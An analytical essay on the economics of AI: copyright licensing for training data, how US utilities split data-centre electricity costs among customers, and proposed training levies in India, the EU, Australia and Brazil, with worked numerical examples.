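In a DACS survey of 1,000 artists, 84% said they would license their work for AI if paid, but artists often lack a credible threat to sue. An author who has not registered a book usually cannot claim fixed damages in an American court and would have to prove an actual loss, which might be no more than the fee for one licence. A lawyer is unlikely to take that case for a share of the award. A developer therefore has little reason to offer such an author anything, even where the law favours the author.

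Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, told the Copyright Office that a company worth billions might be able to pay for training data but that startups would be shut out. The firm stands to gain from free data, but the prices in the table support its point, since a single Shutterstock deal costs more than many startups ever raise. Legal uncertainty also hurts startups that do pay. Newton-Rex knows of investors who turned down companies because they licensed their data and would have to compete with others that took it for free.

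Brokers such as Created by Humans and Human Native have tried to connect smaller developers with owners. Developers can also pay later, through a share of revenue. Stability AI licensed 800,000 recordings from an audio company on these terms when Newton-Rex worked there. A startup with no sales owes almost nothing under such a contract, and the owner bears the risk that the startup never makes a sale.

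## Who pays for data-centre electricity: tariffs and special contracts

AI developers in the United States can buy electricity in two ways. They can negotiate a private price with the local utility in a special contract, or pay a published tariff that applies to every user of their size. In most states a public commission has to approve both, but other customers can still pay some of a data centre's costs.

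### How a utility recovers its costs

Most Americans get their electricity over lines owned by a private company with a local monopoly. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026), a review partly funded by Google's charitable arm, explains how state commissions set the company's prices. The company may recover its running costs and earn a fixed return on the depreciated value of its investments. With $10 billion invested, an allowed return of 7% and running costs of $1.3 billion, it can collect $2 billion a year.

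The commission then divides the $2 billion among households, businesses and factories, aiming to charge each group what it costs to serve. Experts disagree about how to divide the cost of a line that everyone uses, so each group pays for studies showing that its share should be smaller. In states where power stations compete, the utility also passes on the market price of power.

This system suited growth that came from thousands of new homes and shops. A single data centre can use as much power as a city, and the utility has to build for it before anyone knows how much it will use. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025), a study from Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, describes several ways other customers can end up paying the cost.

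Households can end up paying for long-distance transmission lines built partly for data centres. In December 2023 PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, approved $5 billion of new lines, partly because power stations were closing and partly because of data centres, mainly in Virginia. It assigned about half the cost to Virginia's utilities and about 10% to Maryland's. Maryland's three large private utilities recover an average of 66% of their transmission costs from households, so Maryland households would pay roughly $330 million towards lines they did little to make necessary. PJM argues that new lines make supply more reliable for everyone, and it allocates half the cost by simulating who benefits.

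Large users can also reduce their share of grid costs by cutting consumption during the few peak hours that determine it. This can lower prices for everyone, but it also moves part of the cost of existing lines onto customers who can't cut back.

### Paying for capacity that a site does not use

Suppose a utility builds lines for a 100 MW data centre and charges $10 per kilowatt a month for them. If the site draws its full 100 MW, it pays $12 million a year, which covers the cost. If it draws only 30 MW, it pays $3.6 million and the utility recovers the other $8.4 million from its other customers. A minimum charge makes the site pay for a fixed share of the capacity it reserved, even if it uses less.

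| Minimum charge | Site drawing 30 MW pays | Other customers pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.6 million | $8.4 million |
| 65% of reserved capacity | $7.8 million | $4.2 million |
| 85% of reserved capacity | $10.2 million | $1.8 million |

Other customers would pay less than this if the utility could sell the spare capacity to someone else, as it might in a fast-growing area. They could also pay more later, because power lines last for decades, longer than most of the contracts. If the site closes when its contract ends, the utility will try to recover the remaining cost of the lines from its other customers.

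### Contracts that outsiders cannot read

A special contract sets a price for one customer. If that price is below the cost of serving the customer, the utility can ask to raise other customers' rates in its next rate case. Martin and Peskoe reviewed 40 commission proceedings on special contracts with data centres and found that commissions often approved the contracts in short orders with little analysis. The commissions also routinely granted utilities' requests for confidentiality. Few outsiders took part, since a consumer group would have to spend a lot to contest one contract whose effect on each household's bill might be tiny.

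The legal standard also varies by state. Kansas allows its regulators to approve a special rate to bring in jobs and tax revenue, and Mississippi has removed its commission's authority to review contracts between utilities and data centres.

The best-documented case of cost shifting involved a discount for a small non-profit utility, not a data centre. Duke Energy was losing the business of such utilities to a more efficient power company, so it offered one of them a contract worth $325 million less than the existing deal. Duke's internal documents, which became public only because the rival sued, contained a plan to "shift the cost of the discount" to its other customers. The case shows that a utility can have both a motive and a plan to shift costs, but Martin and Peskoe cannot show how often data-centre contracts do so, because the terms are secret. They accept that a utility could instead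 overcharge a data centre to subsidise its other customers, though they doubt that such an offer would attract one. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite a study of four states that estimated a typical 100 MW data centre paid $3.4 million more in 2025 than it cost to serve.

Utilities have a financial interest in growth because they earn a return on lines and power stations but usually none on fuel. A utility allowed a 7% return can collect $70 million a year on a new $1 billion project, though part of that money goes to its lenders. The commission is supposed to reject unnecessary projects, but the utility supplies most of the evidence, and a governor may already have announced the data centre. This resembles regulatory capture through information and political pressure more than bribery.

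Charles River Associates' *Retail rate trends in the US* (2026) gives a version of the utilities' reply, attributing recent rate increases mainly to operating expenses that utilities recover at cost. It finds no material improvement in utilities' earnings and says new tariffs will protect existing customers. That is a reasonable defence of past increases, but it does not cover the profits utilities will earn on what they are about to build. Howland's *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* (2026) reports that American Electric Power (AEP) had 84 GW of large users under contract in October 2026, 22% more than before.

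### Ohio's tariff

AEP's Ohio subsidiary received so many connection requests from data centres that it stopped connecting new ones. In May 2024 it asked the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) for a special tariff, under which data centres would pay for at least 90% of their maximum demand for ten years. Two rival settlements followed (PUCO 2025). Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the first, along with power companies and a manufacturers' group. The signatories of the second included AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and Walmart, and the commission adopted it in July 2025.

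Ohio's administered price therefore came out of a negotiation, as many music royalties do. But households were represented in this one, and the result was public. *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026), from the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, says the technology companies' version would have put more costs on household bills.

According to the law firm Vorys's summary of the terms, a large new data centre pays for up to 85% of the capacity in its contract, compared with 65% under the previous tariff. Companies without strong credit ratings and ample cash must put up more collateral. The site has up to four years to build up its use, and the contract then lasts at least another eight years. A customer that leaves early pays an exit fee.

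Requests fell sharply. The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026) gives the figures:

| Stage | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Interest before the tariff | 30,000 MW |
| Developers willing to pay for an engineering study | About 13,000 MW |
| Developers who signed a contract | 5,642 MW |

AEP Ohio says the tariff filtered out speculative projects. *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich 2026) quotes an AEP Ohio director calling the developers behind them "tire kickers." The Ohio Manufacturers' Association replies that the utility never used the 30,000 MW in its planning forecasts, so dropping it proves little. The association has a point about the 30,000 MW, since developers could express interest for free and may have approached several utilities about the same project. The later drop is better evidence, because developers of more than 7,000 MW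 had agreed to pay for a study and then declined to sign once they saw what they would owe.

Some of those projects may have been genuine but too risky for a 12-year commitment, and the figures don't distinguish these from speculative ones. But the tariff has not driven data centres out of Ohio. AEP already had contracts for 12,219 MW there before the tariff, and most of the growth that Howland reports comes from a single 10.4 GW site in the state. That site could draw about as much power as all of AEP Ohio's present customers use at peak demand.

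The manufacturers have appealed to the Ohio Supreme Court, arguing that a utility should not be able to single out one industry. The commission's answer, given in its order, is that data centres bring risks "not present with other types of customers," as quoted by EPRI, a research institute that utilities largely fund. In August 2026 the commission also required data centres to give AEP Ohio notice before increasing their electricity use, according to The Times Leader's *PUCO takes steps to limit data center power cost increase* (2026).

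Oregon has passed a law requiring a separate rate for data centres, and Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, proposed a rate class for users above 25 MW with 14-year contracts. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) explains that a separate class lets the commission assign the cost of a new high-voltage line to very large users. Utilities usually pool the cost of power stations and high-voltage lines and divide it among customer groups according to demand, so a new line for one site otherwise raises everyone's charges.

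### Higher prices for power itself

A minimum charge for lines does not stop data centres from raising the price of power for everyone. Through its capacity auctions, PJM pays every power station the same price to be available at peak times. Suppose existing customers need 100,000 MW and the price is $100 per megawatt per day, so they pay $10 million a day. Data centres then add 10,000 MW, so PJM has to accept more expensive offers and the price rises to $150. The data centres pay $1.5 million a day, and existing customers pay $5 million a day more than before.

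PJM's independent monitor estimates this effect by recalculating each auction without data centres. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the 2028–29 auction to data centres, and $29.4 billion over the last four auctions. PJM serves about 67 million people, so the four-year total is about $440 per person, including the share that businesses and data centres pay. In the first half of 2026, the capacity effect added $11.11 to the cost of each megawatt-hour, or 9.7% of the total. A household using 800 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $9 more a month if its supplier passed on the average cost.

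In the auction for 2027–28, about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres came from sites not yet built, according to Utility Dive. If forecasts are too high, customers are paying now for demand that will never arrive, which is why the Ohio manufacturers want independent checks on the forecasts. Ohio's tariff helps indirectly, because a signed contract with a minimum charge is a better basis for a forecast than an expression of interest.

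The monitor wants data centres to buy their capacity in a separate auction, so that they pay for the extra power stations. *Capacity Markets for Large Loads under Supply-Chain Constraints* (2026) analyses a related rule that requires data centres to supply their own capacity. PJM capped the 2027–28 capacity price at about $333 per megawatt per day; it would otherwise have been nearly $530. For a 100 MW site, the cap reduces the annual capacity bill from $19 million to $12 million. A data centre that has to build its own supply pays the true cost, so it has more reason to limit its demand. However, the rule does not correct for growth in other customers' demand, and it can discourage new power stations in a neighbouring market that is also short of capacity.

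Texas has no capacity auction, but the effect appears there too. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled what would happen if developers built all 371 data centres they had announced, which would draw 38.9 GW by 2030. Household electricity would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour from May to October, or about $16 a month for a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices would cause 68% of the increase, and charges for new lines would cause the rest. The increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents, depending on which past year's weather they used.

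Developers will probably not build everything they have announced. But in the model, building a quarter of the planned capacity still caused about 60% of the wholesale increase expected from building all of it, so the increase would not shrink in proportion to the capacity left unbuilt.

Zhou and colleagues also compared policy changes. Excluding data centres when dividing the cost of new lines raised the household increase to 1.87 cents, while allowing new gas plants beside the data centres lowered it to 0.92 cents. In this comparison, where a state allowed power stations affected bills more than how it shared the cost of lines. But a gas plant beside a data centre also puts exhaust near its neighbours, as in Memphis, so the cheaper option for households across Texas could be worse for people living nearby.

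### Studies that find lower bills

New demand can also lower prices. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year to maintain and delivers 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for the grid. A data centre then buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours and pays 5 cents on each towards the grid, or $100 million a year. The other customers now pay only 9 cents. If connecting the data centre adds $200 million a year to the cost of the grid, they pay 11 cents instead.

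Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, find that the first case was more common until recently. They estimate that data centres lowered the average household's rate by about 6% between 2019 and 2024. Simply comparing states would be unreliable, because developers may choose places where they expect power to stay cheap. The researchers instead used the length of highway planned for each state in the 1947 interstate plan, which helps predict where data centres went and should have no other effect on electricity prices once they account for population and income.

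That assumption is debatable, since highways also attract warehouses and factories, whose demand spreads fixed costs in the same way. The highway plan is also a fairly weak predictor of data centres, but the researchers used a test designed for that problem, and it still ruled out an increase. Two of the three researchers work for EPRI. A larger limitation is that the study period ends before PJM's high capacity prices took effect in June 2025. Watten and colleagues warn that supply shortages could reverse their result.

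The consultancy E3 (2026) studied Dominion's system in Virginia for CloudHQ, a data-centre developer. Dominion's household rate in 2023 was 13.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. E3 modelled 2,187 scenarios without the data centres, and the rate was higher than this in 98% of them. The highest was 13.8 cents, so even the result most favourable to CloudHQ is that data centres saved households about 3%.

E3's review *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) reports that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found no link between growing demand and rising rates, except in PJM. It also cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average rate increase in some counties after their first data centre arrived.

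These findings conflict less than they seem to. Until 2024 most grids had spare capacity that cost little to use. PJM's capacity auction for 2027–28 fell 6,623 MW short of what PJM needed for reliable supply. Rivera Rivota and colleagues report that average household prices roughly tracked inflation from 2019 to 2024 and rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025, though storms, ageing equipment and gas prices also contributed. A fall in rates before 2025 is therefore a poor guide to what the next data centre will cost a region already short of power.

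### Pledges, federal pressure and community payments

In January 2026 Donald Trump told technology companies to "pay their own way." *Data centers make easy targets for rising energy bills*, from AEI, a free-market think tank that considers data centres a poor scapegoat for high bills, reports that Microsoft quickly promised not to let its sites raise electricity rates or to seek property-tax breaks. In March seven large technology companies signed a White House "Ratepayer Protection Pledge." Such pledges set no price, and a utility commission can enforce them only by writing them into a tariff or contract. A company could also pay for every wire to its site and believe it had kept its pledge, while its demand still raised the price of capacity for everyone else.

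In January the federal administration and 13 governors from both parties urged PJM to have technology companies bid for 15-year contracts that would pay for new power stations. PJM responded with a faster connection process for data centres that build their own supply. Those that don't may have to cut their use or switch to backup generators when power is scarce. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has also ordered PJM to write rules for data centres located at existing power stations. Under these rules, a station could not leave the grid to serve a data centre unless the station's owner or the data centre paid for the resulting upgrades.

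In August 2026 five data-centre companies also agreed to contribute to AEP's assistance programme in Ohio, which helps people who struggle with their bills. *Data centers donate to AEP Ohio bills fund* (Donaldson, 2026) reports a total of $18 million, while *Few Ohioans facing higher electric bills will benefit* (Shillcock, 2026) reports $8.4 million. AEP says that each $1 million helps about 2,600 people, so the lower sum would reach about 21,000 in a territory with roughly 1.5 million customers.

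By coincidence, the 100 MW site in the earlier example would also leave others to pay $8.4 million a year if it had no minimum charge. Unlike a tariff, a gift goes to people in need, but the companies choose its size and can stop giving. Like any fixed payment, it also does not discourage them from reserving more capacity than they will use.

Host communities may not gain much in other ways. According to Benzinga's *New Research Shows Billion-Dollar Data Centers Enrich Metro Areas*, the Georgia Tech paper by Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng finds that metropolitan counties capture most of the economic benefits, while many rural counties see only limited improvement. If a rural county also gives up property tax to attract the site, its residents may be subsidising the data centre through both their electricity bills and the lost tax revenue.

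### Carbon in the electricity price

Data centres in the EU already pay for carbon, mostly through their electricity bills, because power stations pass on the price of their carbon permits. If a permit costs €70 and gas-fired stations set the price of electricity all year, a 100 MW site running constantly would pay about €25 million for carbon, unless it had fixed its electricity price in a long-term contract. A site also needs permits for its own generators if their combined fuel input exceeds 20 MW.

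The United States has no national carbon price. California, Washington and a group of north-eastern states charge power stations for carbon, so data centres there pay some of that charge through their electricity bills. Ohio, Texas and Tennessee have no such charge, and a developer that runs gas turbines beside its data centre in Memphis pays nothing for the carbon dioxide they emit.

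## Proposed levies and statutory licences for AI

American regulators set prices for the electricity that data centres use. Several governments, a think tank and one AI company have proposed ways to charge for AI training, though the Digital Creators Coalition, an alliance of creative industry groups, says a statutory payment for training would have no precedent anywhere.

### The proposals

India has published the most detailed official plan. In December 2025 a committee of its Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed letting developers train on any work they can lawfully access. Copyright owners would receive a royalty but could not refuse the use of their work. LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* reports that the committee rejected both a wider version of fair dealing (India's narrower counterpart to fair use)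 and an exception for text and data mining (the automated copying and analysis of large collections), neither of which would have required payment. Developers would owe nothing until they launched a commercial product, according to Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model* (2025). A single non-profit body would collect the royalties for both members and non-members.

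In March 2026 Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, called for a levy on the revenue of every company that supplies AI models in Europe. Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe* (2026) quotes his plan for a central fund "dedicated to investing in new content creation" and cultural industries. In return, developers could legally train on anything freely accessible online. Reported rates range from 1% to 5% of revenue, and Mistral did not confirm a figure.

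Open Future, a European think tank that campaigns for openly shared knowledge, published a fuller version in November. *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes that companies pay a percentage of their EU revenue from supplying access to models, wherever they trained them. Copyright owners would lose their right to opt out of commercial training on work that anyone can read online, but paywalled work would stay outside the scheme. Part of the money would go to libraries, museums, public broadcasters and projects such as Wikipedia.

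Australia is considering two options, which Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026) describes as a compulsory contribution to a central fund and a minimum number of deals that a company must sign before using unprotected online material. EconoTimes' *Some Grayndler Artists Question Australia's AI Copyright Options* (2026) reports that owners could use digital protections to block training.

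Brazil's AI bill relies more on bargaining. It would require developers to disclose which protected works they used, let owners prohibit the use, and entitle owners to payment, which they could negotiate individually or as a group.

| Proposal | Who pays, and on what | Who sets the price | Who can refuse | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Developers, on revenue from commercial systems | A committee appointed by the government | No owner of work that a developer can lawfully access | Registered owners, through one collecting body |
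| Mistral | Companies supplying models in Europe, on revenue | Not settled | Owners who keep their work off the open web | A fund for new work and culture |
| Open Future | Companies supplying model access in the EU, on EU revenue | Not settled | Owners who restrict access to their work | Creators and owners, with a reserved share for authors and performers; libraries and other public sources |
| Australia: fund | AI companies, on a base not yet announced | Not settled | Owners who use digital protections | Creators, through a central fund |
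| Australia: minimum number of deals | AI companies, under each contract | The two parties | Owners who use digital protections | Owners who get a deal |
| Brazil | Commercial developers, for the works they use | The parties, within principles set by law | Any owner who prohibits the use | Owners, directly or through a society |

None of these proposals has become law. The Brazilian Senate passed its bill in December 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies set up a special committee on it in 2025. In a letter of 2 November 2026 to Australia's prime minister, the Digital Creators Coalition (2026) wrote that India "has not moved forward" after objections from the American government, creators and technology companies. The coalition opposes the Indian plan, so it has a reason to describe the plan as abandoned. Open Future submitted its paper to a European Commission consultation. Australia expects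 draft legislation early in 2027.

### Where the charge falls

A developer can avoid some of these charges by training in another country. In November an Australian parliamentary committee recommended making it easier for creators to get paid by companies that train large language models in Australia. Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators' work*, notes that the committee did not explain how the payment would work. Suppose a developer gains A$30 million a year by training in Australia rather than elsewhere, and the annual charge for training there is A$50 million. The developer will train elsewhere and still sell its chatbot in Australia, and the fund will receive nothing.

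Open Future avoids this by basing the charge on sales, as Australia's charge on digital advertising does. The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* describes a similar idea, in which a company buys a permit whose price reflects the value of access to the Australian market. A developer could then escape payment only by giving up its Australian customers.

A charge on sales needs a rule for which sales count. Suppose an office suite costs €25 a month without an AI assistant and €30 with one, while the assistant alone costs €20. The AI revenue could be the extra €5, or €13.33 if the accountant divides the €30 in proportion to the separate prices. At a 3% rate, the company owes 15 cents under the first rule and 40 cents under the second. Spotify's dispute with songwriters over bundles was about the same choice. Open Future also doesn't specify how to charge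 a company that uses a model inside its own service without selling access to it, which matters a great deal for search engines.

The choice of base also helps to explain who supports a levy. If Mistral earns 80% of its revenue in Europe and an American rival earns 20%, a 3% levy on European revenue takes 2.4% of Mistral's total revenue and 0.6% of the rival's. Mistral's gain would therefore come not from the levy itself but from the right to train at home without checking for opt-outs. In *AI companies should pay a content levy in Europe*, Mensch complains that American and Chinese developers already train under permissive or non-existent rules. Open Future consulted Mistral and Black Forest Labs, a German image-model developer, while drafting its own plan, though it takes sole responsibility for the result.

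### Objections from owners

Creators' groups object mainly to losing the right to refuse. In October 2026 publishers and other copyright owners wrote to Australia's prime minister that both of the government's options would mean "flipping the default so that content may be taken without permission". They also argued that a fund would destroy the growing market in voluntary licences. The News Media Alliance (2026), an American publishers' association, published their letter.

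That loss would fall unevenly. News Corp's right to refuse is valuable, since OpenAI pays it about $50 million a year. An illustrator whom no developer has ever contacted has the same right but earns nothing from it. Under Open Future's plan, News Corp could still license whatever it keeps behind a paywall, while the illustrator would receive a small payment from the fund. India's plan would be harsher on large owners because it covers everything a developer can lawfully access, which seems to include articles the developer reads through an ordinary subscription.

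Australian collecting societies disagree with each other for similar reasons. In 2025 the government consulted on three options: the current voluntary licensing, a statutory licence, or extended collective licensing, under which a society can also license the works of non-members who have not opted out. Screenrights (2025), a society for film and television, backed extended collective licensing because it would give smaller owners access to licensing. Screenrights might have run such a scheme, so it had an interest too. *Response to CAIRG ‘Copyright and AI Consultation Paper’* (2025), by Copyright Agency, a society for text and images, argued that there was no market failure.

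Rod Sims, who designed Australia's first news bargaining code, argues that AI companies could negotiate. According to Australasian Lawyer, Sims said they would have to deal with far fewer suppliers than a supermarket does, "let alone successful digital distributors like Spotify or Netflix". The supermarket comparison is fair for publishers, who want to sell and are easy to find, but poor for the millions of people who have posted something online. Spotify is also an awkward example, because in the United States it gets most of its song rights through a statutory licence so that it doesn't have to find every songwriter.

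The option of a minimum number of deals resembles Sims's code, under which a platform avoided arbitration by signing enough publishers. If the minimum were 20, a developer would sign the 20 cheapest adequate sellers, then use everyone else's unprotected work for free. Owners would compete for those 20 deals, which would lower the price even for the owners who got them.

Some owners reject any payment scheme that allows training without consent. Bansal points out that Australian policy and litigation are moving in different directions. Four days before the committee reported, Shine Lawyers began investigating a class action against OpenAI, Google and other developers, on the ground that they should have asked for consent first.

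### Developers who offer to pay and developers who refuse

Technology companies and their associations have taken different positions on licensing. In India the industry association Nasscom told the government to leave licensing to the market, in a submission that the Digital Creators Coalition quotes approvingly. In Australia the technology industry's association also supported voluntary licensing and opposed the two compulsory models (AIIA 2025). But in July 2026 AI companies offered to pay into an Australian creators' fund every year in exchange for a copyright exception for text and data mining, according to Australasian Lawyer's *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse*.

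The difference follows from what each company would face without a deal. Australia has no general fair use defence, and in October 2025 its attorney-general, Rowland, ruled out a free exception in *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*, so a company that wants to train there has a clear reason to buy permission. Where the law is uncertain, as in the United States, developers and copyright owners can both prefer a voluntary market to a statutory licence because each side expects to win in court. In the experiments on settling lawsuits, plaintiffs and defendants who had read the same evidence also overestimated how far the court would favour their own side.

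The July offer came with promises of data-centre investment worth tens of billions of dollars, which gives a government a reason to set the charge low. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, responded that month by insisting that artists must control the price of their work. By September the press had obtained the options that would take that control away, and the Digital Creators Coalition complained that nothing material had changed since July. Albanese faced competing pressure from a few very large investors and a coalition of publishers, record companies and famous musicians.

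### The European Parliament's objection

On 10 March 2026, ten days before Mensch's article, the European Parliament adopted a resolution opposing any global licence for AI companies to train "in exchange for a flat-rate payment". According to Open Future's *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing* (2026), the Parliament wants voluntary collective licences, a public register of opt-outs and a presumption that a developer used a work unless the developer can show otherwise.

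Mensch's levy and Open Future's plan both look very much like what the Parliament rejected, although Open Future's plan excludes paywalled work and calls the payment a remuneration claim rather than a licence. Only the Commission can propose EU legislation, and the resolution does not bind it, but the Parliament would have to approve any resulting law.

Open Future criticises the resolution because owners can already negotiate together, and because developers have no reason to pay for public content while training on it carries little legal risk. This explains well why voluntary licences are scarce. However, the Parliament's presumption of use would raise that risk, because developers could no longer rely on owners being unable to prove that their work was copied. Whether this would be enough depends on how many owners could afford to sue, and most individuals could not.

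### Treaties and constitutions

International treaties also limit compulsory licences. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, lets a country permit copying without the owner's consent only in certain special cases, and only if the copying does not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. The World Trade Organization (WTO) applies similar conditions to its members.

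Payment helps with the third test, because an author who receives a fair sum has lost less. It helps less with the second, because if owners normally sell training licences, a law that lets developers train without buying one takes over part of that market. The 280 or so existing deals are therefore evidence against a statutory licence under the treaties, as well as against fair use in American courts. Open Future's plan is easier to defend on this point than India's, since it leaves paywalled work to the market and covers mostly material that nobody was licensing. A licence for nearly everything on the open web is still hard to call a special case, as the first test requires. The American song royalty raises no such problem, because Berne expressly allows compulsory licences for recording songs.

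The Digital Creators Coalition adds that a fund reserved for Australians would break a promise in Australia's trade agreement with the United States to treat American owners equally. A country that takes away foreign authors' right to refuse cannot easily limit the compensation to its own citizens. A European fund that paid everyone equally might send much of its money abroad, since a large part of the text on the web is in English.

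These limits are hard to enforce. Only governments can bring a WTO case. In 2000 a WTO panel found that an American law letting many bars and shops play broadcast music for free breached the tests. The United States kept the law and paid $3.3 million in compensation to cover three years. A country that wanted to host AI training might well accept a price like that, although a larger trading partner could retaliate in other ways.

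Sims warned that foreign owners could also challenge Australia's proposals in court, because the constitution requires the government to give "just terms" when it acquires property. In 2012 the High Court rejected a similar challenge from record labels, which objected to a legal limit on what radio stations pay to play recordings. It did so partly because the labels' rights had always been subject to that limit. Copyright in books has no such limit for AI training, so the 2012 case only partly helps the government. However, a fair rate might itself count as just terms.

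The court struck down an earlier Australian levy for a more technical reason. Parliament had created a royalty on blank tapes to compensate for home copying, and in 1993 the court decided by four to three that it was a tax. The constitution does not allow a law that imposes a tax to deal with other subjects, and Parliament had put the royalty in a copyright act. A government can avoid this problem by passing the charge as a separate law. The question of whether such a payment is a tax has also come up in India, where *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright* (Scaria, 2026) analyses the committee's plan.

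### What each creator would get

No proposal gives enough detail to calculate a payment, so the inputs below are illustrative. Suppose AI companies earn €10 billion a year in the EU and pay 3% of that into a fund.

- The fund receives €300 million.
- Administration takes 10%, which leaves €270 million.
- Libraries and other public sources receive 30% of the rest, which leaves €189 million.
- Five million creators share that equally and receive about €38 each.

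The table changes the rate and the number of recipients and keeps everything else the same.

| Rate | 500,000 recipients | 5 million recipients | 50 million recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | €126 | €12.60 | €1.26 |
| 3% | €378 | €37.80 | €3.78 |
| 5% | €630 | €63 | €6.30 |

The payments rise in proportion to revenue, so if the industry earned €50 billion in the EU, the €38 would become €189. An author with one eligible book in the Anthropic settlement gets a single payment of about $1,560. The rates reported for Mistral's plan are far below the royalty that works best in Peukert's model, which is about half of sales. That royalty would bring five million creators €630 each.

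The assumption of 10% for administration holds only if there are few claimants. If it cost €10 to identify, check and pay each person, administration would cost €50 million for five million claimants, or 17% of the fund, and €500 million for fifty million claimants, which is more than the fund collects.

Equal shares are also unlikely. Suppose the fund paid by past earnings, and the most successful 1% of the five million received half of the money. Those 50,000 people would get €1,890 each, and the others would get about €19. A fund could instead spend the €189 million on 9,450 grants of €20,000 for new work, which is closer to what Mensch proposed. Unlike an equal share of €38, a grant of that size could pay for part of a novel. But more than 99% of the creators whose work trained the models would receive nothing, and a committee would choose the recipients, as already happens with the cultural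 funds attached to copying levies.

### Dividing the pool when nobody can trace the works

A fairer division would pay each owner according to how much the work improved the model. One way to measure this is to train the model again without the work and see how much worse it gets, but this fails when works overlap. Suppose a model is trained on two newspapers' reports of the same event and a third article about something else. The reports add 6 to the model's value, whether it is trained on one or both, and the third article adds 4. Removing either report leaves the value at 10, so neither newspaper would be paid, although removing both would reduce the value by 6.

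The economist Lloyd Shapley devised a better rule in 1953. It pays each owner the amount their work adds to the works before it, averaged over every possible order of adding the works one at a time. Each report adds 6 when it comes before the other and nothing when it comes after, so each newspaper gets 3. The owner of the third article gets 4, and the payments add up to 10.

The number of calculations makes this impossible for a real model. Each combination of works needs its own trained model, and three works have seven combinations while twenty have more than a million. Researchers can estimate the values for a small sample or for large groups of works, but paying each author would require far more precise estimates.

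Even an exact calculation could reward the wrong person. If the second report were a copy that somebody had posted under a different name, the rule would give that person 3 and cut the real author's share from 6 to 3. The rule measures how much a text contributes, not who wrote it, so the fund would still need a register of owners and someone to settle disputes.

That leaves cruder measures, such as the past sales and counts of works that image libraries already use. A fund that counted works would need developers to disclose what they had trained on. The permit scheme in The Strategist would avoid tracing and make payments regardless of what is in a dataset. It would model them on Australia's Public Lending Right, which compensates authors and publishers because libraries lend their books. This is cheap because a system for paying authors already exists. But it suits people whose books are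 in libraries much better than illustrators, bloggers or photographers, who would all need new records.

India's plan pays registered owners, which keeps the list of claimants manageable. Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* objects that this gives nothing to Wikipedia or other public sources that models depend on. Open Future reserves a share for such sources, taken from what creators would otherwise receive. In the example, a 30% share reduces the payment to each of the five million creators by €16.20 a year.

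### Money that stops at the publisher

The €38 is what the author would receive if the money went straight to them. If a fund paid the publisher instead and the contract gave the author half, the author would receive €19. If the contract did not mention AI, the author might have to argue for any share.

Open Future's plan guarantees authors and performers a share of the payments and makes that claim impossible to waive, so a publisher could not require a new author to sign it away. SoundExchange gives performers similar protection in American internet radio by paying them directly. A publisher could still offer a smaller advance, and an author with few alternatives might have to accept it. *Win-Win*, an article in the Chicago-Kent Law Review, also seeks to remove copyright obstacles to training while making sure that authors get paid, and argues that the EU's AI Act fails to do this.

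Mensch's fund would pay for future work, so publishers' contracts would not decide who gets the money, but publishers might still receive some of it. Torregano (2026), in *Mistral Proposes a Fund for Culture*, reports that in France, Sacem, the society for songwriters and music publishers, cautiously welcomed the idea, while producers wanted voluntary licences. Producers own large catalogues and can expect to do well in a negotiation. A songwriter with a few hundred songs has less to lose from a fund, especially if the society that distributes the money already pays her.
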